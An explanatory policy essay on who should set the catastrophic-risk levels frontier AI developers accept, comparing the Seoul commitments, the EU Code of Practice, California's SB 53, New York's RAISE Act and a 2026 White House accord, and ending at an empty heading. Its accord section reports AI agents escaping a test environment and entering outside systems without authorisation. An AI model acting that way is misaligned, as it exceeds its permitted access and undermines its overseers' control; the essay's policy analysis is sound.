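# Should governments set or approve the catastrophic-risk levels that frontier AI developers may accept?

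## What a risk tolerance is and how a government can take part in choosing it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their models could contribute to catastrophes such as a deliberately started epidemic or a long power grid failure. This danger is usually called catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of very large harm from one incident. California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer that releases a capable model accepts some of this risk on behalf of everyone who could be harmed, and today the developer also decides how much to accept. It is an open question in AI policy whether governments should make that decision instead, or at least have to approve it.

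Suppose testers find that a developer's newly trained model can guide a person with modest laboratory training through much of the work of making a dangerous pathogen. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, filters conversations and closes suspicious accounts. The testers can still occasionally get round these safeguards, so somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

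### Risk, residual risk and risk tolerance

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. Suppose the developer's specialists consider only one harm, an attack that kills 1,000 people. They estimate that somebody makes a serious attempt once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and that help from the unprotected model would raise the chance of success by one percentage point. The unprotected model would then add 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, to the yearly likelihood of such an attack. As far as the testers can tell, the safeguards stop nine in ten misuse attempts, which reduces the added likelihood to 1 in 5,000 a year.

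The 1 in 500 is the inherent risk, and the 1 in 5,000 is the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts these standard terms from older industries. Both figures count only what the model adds to a danger that already existed, which specialists call marginal risk. Marginal risk depends heavily on the starting point. If a rival has already released a similar model, the developer can argue that its own adds almost nothing. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can climb unnoticed when every company measures from a baseline that keeps moving.

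A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk that the decision-maker will accept. Given the same evidence, a developer with a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 a year can release the model, while one with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 has to keep working until its safeguards stop nineteen attempts in twenty.

A risk tolerance expressed as the likelihood of a given harm is called a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a usable threshold must specify not only a number but also the kind of harm, the period, the territory and how direct the causal link must be. A threshold that counts only harm within twelve months, for instance, would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to build. Companies have sometimes specified the harm but not its acceptable probability. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review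 of twelve company frameworks, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not state what probability of that harm it would accept.

Acceptance criteria, the wider category, are the written rules a developer uses to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable. They may include a risk threshold, other kinds of rules, or both. One such rule, common in British safety law, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of further ones would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

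### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

Most frontier developers base their decisions on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards. The developer in the example might require safeguards that stop nine in ten misuse attempts once a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds by one percentage point. This rule doesn't state an acceptable level of risk, but it implies one. A model just below the threshold needs no safeguards and adds a yearly risk of almost 1 in 500. A model exactly at the threshold, with the safeguards, adds 1 in 5,000. A much stronger model that raises the chance of success by five percentage points, with the same safeguards, adds 1 in 1,000. The rule permits all three models, so a developer that follows it tolerates a yearly risk of nearly 1 in 500, even if nobody at the company has calculated it.

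*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a general relation between risk tolerance, capability level and the required strength of safeguards, in which fixing any two determines the third. A developer that publishes the capability level and the safeguards has therefore chosen a tolerance, though outsiders can rarely work out what it is. They would need the developer's estimates of how many people attempt attacks and how often they succeed. They would also need a more precise rule than most companies have published. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful.

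The hidden tolerance can also change even if the rule's wording doesn't. If serious attempts become twice as frequent, a model just below the line adds a risk of nearly 1 in 250 a year. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on monitoring such outside changes.

Capability thresholds are still defensible, because testers can measure what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the yearly likelihood of an attack. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, treats them as a workable compromise in its *Issue Brief*. Koessler and colleagues also recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. But they want companies to start from a stated risk threshold, model how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would become too high. The company's risk tolerance would then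 be written down, so others could dispute it.

### How large the risk is, and how much is acceptable

The size of the risk is a technical question, and virologists, security specialists and forecasters can use evidence to argue about whether the 1 in 5,000 figure is right. How much risk is acceptable is a question about values and can't be settled by experiment. Two people can agree on every figure in the example and still disagree about release because only one of them thinks faster medical research is worth the added danger.

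Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in the value question: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty. As an example of the third, suppose specialists estimate the risk at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000. A cautious decision-maker might use the higher figure, while another might use the middle of the range. They cannot make this choice from the data alone, because it depends on how bad they think it is to hold back a safe model compared with releasing a dangerous one.

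Average deaths per year are not enough to set a tolerance either. An attack that would kill 1,000 people and has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year averages 0.2 deaths a year, the same as a machine that kills one worker every five years, but many regulators set separate limits for single deaths and for many deaths in one event. Their limits also vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Differences in benefits and in the costs of prevention may explain part of that gap, but how much weight to give them is a value judgement.

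The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* summarises a meeting of experts from AI, nuclear power and aviation, held during the 2025 AI Action Summit in France. The experts said that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?", and that expressing that decision as a number can hide how far it rests on values.

A company board can make this value judgement too, and does so each time it approves a release, so the case for government needs a further premise. That premise is usually that most of the people who would be harmed are outside the company and have no say in its decisions. Campos and colleagues hold that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors for the task. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which concerns failure rates for high-risk AI in general,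 goes further and says that neither engineers nor self-certification can settle an acceptable rate. It adds that no major jurisdiction has yet settled one.

### Five roles for a government

"Government involvement" can mean choosing the risk level, checking that a model meets it, or having the power to stop the activity if the model does not. Separating these roles makes much of the disagreement clearer.

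| Role of the government | Who picks the level | Who checks | Who can stop training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Required disclosure | Developer, in published criteria | Developer, with outsiders able to compare words and conduct | Developer |
| Ratification | Developer proposes, government endorses | Developer, or both by agreement | Developer |
| Approval | Developer proposes, government accepts or refuses | Government, or assessors it trusts | Government |
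| Setting | Government | Developer, outside auditor or government, depending on the law | Depends on the law |

A developer that accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year would be willing to release the model with a residual risk of 1 in 5,000. With no government role, it can do so without explaining its decision. Under a duty of disclosure, it must publish its criteria first, and the state may punish it for failing to publish or for breaking its own rules. The EU Code of Practice and SB 53 start from roughly this duty. This duty alone does not give the state power to reject 1 in 1,000 as too high.

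Under ratification, the government reviews the proposed tolerance of 1 in 1,000 and either endorses it or declines to. The developer can proceed either way, but a refusal would be hard to explain to customers, and a court might later consider it.

Under approval, the developer cannot train or release the model until the government accepts its proposed level or its evidence. The evidence would often be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a UK policy brief, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a strong version in which developers above certain levels of computing power would need licences, and only those that meet safety requirements could proceed. Koessler and colleagues mention a narrower design, in which a developer that crosses a risk threshold must notify the regulator, which may then be able to veto the release or have to permit it before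 it goes ahead. If the regulator is too slow or short of staff to respond, the release goes ahead under a veto but is blocked under a permission rule. A regulator that approves models one at a time without ever stating a level still has a tolerance implicit in its decisions, as the developer did in its capability threshold.

Setting means that the government writes the tolerance itself. If it chose 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to halve the share of attempts that get past its safeguards, from one in ten to one in twenty. Campos and colleagues note that in US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures, rather than manufacturers. But a legal limit does not ensure that anyone checks compliance. A government could set a strict tolerance and let developers certify their own compliance, which a developer with optimistic estimates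 might find easier to satisfy than an approval regime with no numerical limit. A government can also combine setting and approval by publishing a limit and requiring a regulator to agree that each model meets it.

A state can check models extensively and still leave the decision to the developer. When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the government said the institute would test models but would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions", according to Out-Law News.

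### What the companies promised in Seoul

Governments have asked companies to define unacceptable risk since at least 2023, when the UK government published a list of safety practices for frontier developers that included setting risk thresholds in advance and being ready to pause. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, publicly promised to do so by agreeing to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

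The wording of the commitments matters because people often cite them as a step towards public control. In the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies commit to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They should define these thresholds "with input from trusted actors, including organisations' respective home governments as appropriate". A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so the text names no role for the governments of other countries where harm might fall. It also doesn't specify who decides when government input is appropriate. Giving input also doesn't mean that a government has ratified the thresholds.

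The companies also do the checking. They promise to develop and deploy a model only if "they assess" that residual risks would stay below the thresholds, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy it at all. They may define the thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or other factors. A company can therefore keep this promise using only capability thresholds, without ever stating a risk tolerance.

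That is largely what happened. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed expressed a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. None documented how the company had arrived at its tolerance either, although the Seoul text calls for companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds. Scores for seeking outside guidance or public input were almost all zero. The reviewers work at SaferAI and graded the companies against a framework that SaferAI itself had proposed, so the overall scores partly measure how closely companies matched that framework. But any reader of the companies' frameworks can check that the probabilities are missing. The review covers only what companies put in writing, and some may have consulted their home governments without recording it.

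In a ministerial statement in Seoul, 27 nations made their own commitment to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, including agreement on when model capabilities could pose severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) still describes the companies' thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, and says outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one because companies often rely on proprietary internal tests.

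## What EU and US state law ask of developers today

Two laws have since turned parts of the Seoul promises into duties. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to do so. The other law is California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Both laws require developers to write down how they decide that a model has become dangerous and what they will do about it, but neither contains a figure for acceptable risk.

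### The EU Code: the developer writes the criteria

The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led its Safety and Security chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, but must then show compliance another way. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

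The chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the developer both sets and applies the acceptance criteria. The Code names four risks in advance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. Adding risk estimates to these definitions is optional.

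In the pathogen example, the developer could use its capability threshold as a tier, but it would have to justify why the threshold keeps the risk acceptable. That justification should reveal the developer's risk tolerance, since it is hard to argue that a risk is low enough without saying how low is enough. But the Code accepts qualitative estimates of likelihood and severity, such as a score of "moderate" or a combination of "unlikely" and "high" impact, so a signatory can comply without stating a numerical likelihood such as 1 in 1,000.

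The developer must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and estimates the residual risk at 1 in 5,000, as before. Its testers may have missed some of the model's capabilities, so that the model actually raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Attackers may also learn to get past the safeguards three times in ten instead of once. The risk is then 0.2 × 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830, and the developer has exceeded its own tolerance without noticing. The Code requires the margin to account for both kinds of error, as well as improvements in the model after the assessment. It sets no minimum size but says the margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose. The developer therefore chooses the margin as well as the criteria in the first instance.

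The duty not to proceed is the strictest part of the chapter. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can foresee that they soon won't be, the Code requires it to add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going on, and to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. This duty goes further than most product law because it covers development as well as release. But each company decides whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria, so two developers with different tolerances can reach opposite decisions about identical models and both comply.

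### What the AI Office sees and what the public sees

Under the European Commission's Code, a developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market. Within five business days of confirming it, the developer must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also give the Office a Model Report for each model. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also contains all the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Developers must also explain how they decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The framework must describe any process by which governments have a say, but a developer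 need not have one.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim version with the main justification and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The AI Office may therefore first see the report on release day, too late to approve the release.

The Code asks signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary of the Model Report if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. As a result, the AI Office may be the only outside body that knows how large a safety margin a company left.

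### What the Commission has approved and what it can stop

In August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assessed the Code as adequate. This means that following the Code is a suitable way to comply with the Act, although under the Code itself adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission has approved the document under which developers write their risk tolerances, but it has not ratified any developer's tolerance, endorsed any company's risk tiers or cleared any model for release.

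Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 allow it to demand documents, to evaluate a model directly or through appointed experts, and to request that a provider add safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

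These powers are considerable, but officials use them after the fact and on one model at a time. The Act sets no risk level for developers to meet beforehand, and a company whose risk tolerance the AI Office considers reckless can still release its model while officials build a case. The Code gives officials one ground for objecting, because it requires tiers and margins to be "appropriate" and they could argue that a very lax tier is not. It is unclear how much weight a court would give to that word.

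### SB 53: a defined harm and a published framework

California's law defines the harm partly by its scale, which must be more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, the enacted text as reproduced by the policy database AGORA). The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the incident must take one of several forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A hacker who closely directs a model while shutting down a power grid therefore seems to fall outside the definition, however many people are harmed.

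The legislature therefore set half of a risk threshold, fixing the severity of the harm but leaving its likelihood to the word "material". It also took a position on marginal risk. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than another foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer can disregard what any textbook explains, but not dangerous instructions that a rival's model already gives out. For information at least, this prevents the moving baseline that Ziosi and colleagues warned about.

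The main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework covering ten topics, including how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute doesn't require the company to make the thresholds measurable, justify them or state what risk it accepts. It has no counterpart to the Code's safety margin, and it doesn't forbid a developer from releasing a model whose risk the developer itself finds unacceptable. But if a company promises in its framework to hold such a model back, the duty to comply makes that promise legally binding.

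The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, whereas the AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size would be at least €15 million. A developer can be fined in California for failing to publish what the law requires, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or departing from its own framework, but not for choosing a high risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would violate a developer's own framework. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer a promise of "appropriate" action to a promise to stop when safeguards fail more than one time in ten, because the Attorney General can check only the more specific promise.

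Under California's SB 53, a large developer releasing a new model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes and justifies the redactions. For models it uses only internally, the developer must send summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as actual harm from a catastrophic risk, to the Office within 15 days.

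The Office cannot refuse a release, and developers don't have to wait for its answer. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law each year and recommend whether to update its definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer," but it is not instructed to consider how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

### SB 1047, New York and Illinois

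Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, and SB 53 was meant to implement its report. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The legislature later removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

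Under the "unreasonable risk" test, courts would have had the final say over the level of risk, rather than developers or a regulator. The legislature gave the standard in words, developers would have applied it first, and a court would have settled any dispute over whether they had applied it correctly. In the pathogen example, a judge might have had to decide whether an added yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 was reasonable, very likely after the model was already in use.

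New York came closer to enacting the same test. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists New York and Illinois among the states that SB 53 inspired. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but audits don't necessarily assess the developer's choice of risk level. In its own framework of May 2025, Anthropic provided for a third-party review about once a year but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", Stelling and colleagues report. Such a review can confirm that a company followed its rules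 without assessing whether those rules allow too much risk.

Two other California bills cover those who assess AI models and developers. As first drafted, SB 813 would have had the state designate private expert bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a safe harbour from liability. These bodies would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk enough, so they, rather than the company or the government, would choose the acceptable level. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct.

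### What developers write when the choice is theirs

The review by Stelling and colleagues is the fullest account of how companies have used this freedom. The reviewers scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% where a framework doesn't mention a topic to 100% for exemplary treatment. They gave firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked every score for consistency between companies. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall reflects companies' choices about what to write rather than limits on what was possible.

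Scores for setting a risk tolerance were even lower, from 3% to 22%. Meta scored highest, almost entirely for describing in words the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale automated fraud. OpenAI scored 16%, xAI 13%, Anthropic 7% and Google DeepMind 4%, although Anthropic had the highest overall score. Only Google DeepMind scored above zero on consulting the public or regulators about the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums, though neither source is a regulator.

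xAI's framework does contain figures, but they measure the model's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy and research organisation that compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU Code, reports that xAI set itself two limits. Its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it should be dishonest less than half the time on a honesty test called MASK. xAI did not connect either limit to a threat scenario. If every refusal stopped an attack, an answer rate of 1 in 20 would reduce the 1 in 500 of the pathogen example to 1 in 10,000. Real attackers can rephrase the question and ask again, so the figure says little about the likelihood of harm.

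The same comparison shows that developers can keep some of their reasoning private. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons-related capabilities. It kept a more specific list of the capabilities that worried it and shared the list only with selected organisations. These included the AI Safety Institute, a government body with no power over Anthropic's criteria. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

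Several frameworks also make the accepted level of risk depend on what competitors do. Meta's threshold for stopping development applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model could stay below the threshold if a rival had an equally dangerous one. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that such clauses let one company's weaker standards lower the baseline for the rest.

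Companies can also rewrite their criteria. During 2025 Google DeepMind made its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research vaguer. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, while the new one makes a comparison to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also added a provision for considering how much risk a model adds to that from competitors' models. xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's revisions, though they acknowledge that a company may tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

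Anthropic made the most consequential revision of 2026 so far in February, when it issued the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. The scores above are for an earlier version. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues cite as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks openly.

The two laws require roughly the same openness about such a revision. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification. The European Commission's Code requires a changelog explaining the change, and the developer must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of its being confirmed. Neither law requires anyone's consent to the change. In California, a developer that has promised to stop at a certain point can withdraw the promise before reaching that point,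 as long as it explains why. A signatory to the Code has less freedom, because the Code's own duty not to proceed would still apply. But the signatory could change the criteria that trigger the duty, and the Commission could object only afterwards.

### Who decides under each law

| Law | Who sets the level | Who sees it | Who can reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developer | AI Office in full; the public in summary, where the Code calls for publication | Nobody before release; afterwards the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
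| California SB 53 | Developer | The public, with redactions; the Office of Emergency Services for summaries on internal use | Nobody; the Attorney General can act on false statements, missing documents or breaches of the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | The public, with redactions | Nobody before release |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | The public and auditors | Nobody before release |
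| California SB 1047 (vetoed) and the RAISE Act before amendment | Legislature, through the words "unreasonable risk" | The public, with redactions; the Attorney General | A court, in a case brought by the Attorney General |

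## The case for leaving the level to developers and checking their work

The EU Code and SB 53 both leave the choice of risk level to the developer. Some people who have helped shape US policy think this approach is right for now, as long as someone outside the company checks its work. The fullest defence of this view is *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice.

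Its argument starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that governments may lock in a policy that doesn't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. It proposes letting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies would then verify the companies' claims, and legislators would use the results to write better rules later. Several contributors have since taken jobs with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

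The claim about expertise is partly right. In the pathogen example, the developer knows better than anyone how its model behaves and how often its safeguards fail. It is much less able to judge how many people will attempt an attack, and the risk estimate depends on that number too. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, concedes that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence.

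Expertise also doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, seems to agree. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which it published, says that setting risk thresholds involves difficult value trade-offs and should follow a multilateral discussion. So the better argument for leaving the level to developers is about timing, and it doesn't assume that their values are superior.

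### What an early rule could get wrong

A rule that sets a fixed threshold for training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, can become outdated in ways that make it too lax and too strict at the same time. The Frontier Model Forum points out that better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people once thought necessary, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the opposite problem in California's vetoed SB 1047. Critics complained that as compute became cheaper, the bill's threshold would come to cover many models nowhere near the frontier, so legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

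This example is a weaker argument against a limit on risk itself. Suppose a law barred developers from adding more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly likelihood of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Better algorithms would change how officials check that limit, but they wouldn't make it obsolete, because it doesn't refer to algorithms or compute. The worry about entrenchment is therefore a good reason to keep compute and capability thresholds out of statutes, but a weaker reason to keep a risk tolerance out.

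Supporters of waiting can answer that a tolerance is useless if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history and may face new kinds of failure. The Forum still allows for risk thresholds once risk can be estimated reliably.

Waiting helps only if disclosure produces the evidence that a later rule would need. Legislators should learn a good deal from SB 53 about what models can do and which safeguards fail. But companies can leave out their risk tolerances, so California could collect reports for years without learning what those tolerances are. *Trust but Verify* calls for going beyond the law with stronger evaluation bodies and fuller incident reporting, and it expects many governments to want assurance about safety testing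 before they allow a model's release. A plan to gather evidence and then legislate needs a way to tell when the evidence is good enough, because otherwise the same uncertainty can justify delaying indefinitely.

### Regulating companies, without a licensing body

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier. A modern AI system often combines several models with other software, and its abilities depend partly on how much computing power it uses when it runs, so an assessment of one model can miss much of the danger. A law aimed at companies could also cover conduct unrelated to a model's properties, such as how a developer guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Annual spending on AI research could determine which companies the law covers.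 They say the chief task of regulation for now is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

This proposal specifies who should be regulated but not how much risk they may take. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it is compatible with light or strict requirements. A government could adopt it and then set a limit for the whole company, which might work better than a limit for each model because a developer could release five models that each add a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000. If each model attracted its own attackers, the company would add a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000.

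Ball argued against licensing in April 2026, after Anthropic announced that it had trained Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that any single licensing body could handle all the risks of a general-purpose technology. He expects both the AI industry and its opponents to pressure such a body politically, and thinks the body would concentrate too much power. He also rejects leaving companies alone, and wants a national transparency standard, federal testing for national-security risks and a network of private inspectors, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Apollo Research, to confirm that developers' safeguards work as claimed.

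Private inspectors could be very useful in the pathogen example. If they found that the safeguards stopped seven in ten misuse attempts rather than nine in ten, the estimated yearly risk would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,700. The developer would still decide whether that risk was too high. Ball's objections apply mainly to approval, where one agency judges every model. They have less force against a legislature that sets a limit for one harm, such as biological attacks, and leaves the checking to the inspectors he favours.

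The federal government already tests some AI models. Agreements with AI companies allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

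### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, accessed computers they were not supposed to. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases of its models accessing outside systems without authorisation.

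The accord is one page of commitments, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company promises four layers of control.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), and to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which findings should stop training or release |
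| Internal team | To empower staff who check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | How well the controls have to work |
| External auditor | To have an independent body assess whether the controls operate "as intended" | What it intends the controls to achieve |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Whether a remaining risk counts as a problem |

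None of the four layers sets an acceptable level of risk. A developer that tolerates a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 and one that tolerates 1 in 10,000 could both satisfy all four, because the auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended. The clause on hacking comes closest to setting a limit. Taken literally, it permits no unintended intrusions, which no developer can guarantee. The accord doesn't specify how many intrusions, or how serious an intrusion, should lead a company to withdraw a model. It also sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

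On 3 December the companies and the administration agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and have "minimum internal standards" for its controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Those standards could include a maximum acceptable risk, but the announcement does not require one.

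The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the accord with reservations. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, values its flexibility and the freedom it gives companies to choose their auditors. He also sees a route to enforcement through the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. A developer that promised an audit and never commissioned one might face an FTC case, but this power would not apply to a developer that honestly described a high tolerance for risk.

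The gaps Londoño identifies include the government's role and the accord's durability. Trump has said he is considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but hasn't explained how it would operate, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord leaves open legislation "over time". Until then a signatory can abandon it, since the text has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, although both companies had joined the Seoul commitments two years earlier.

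### How companies used their own criteria in 2026

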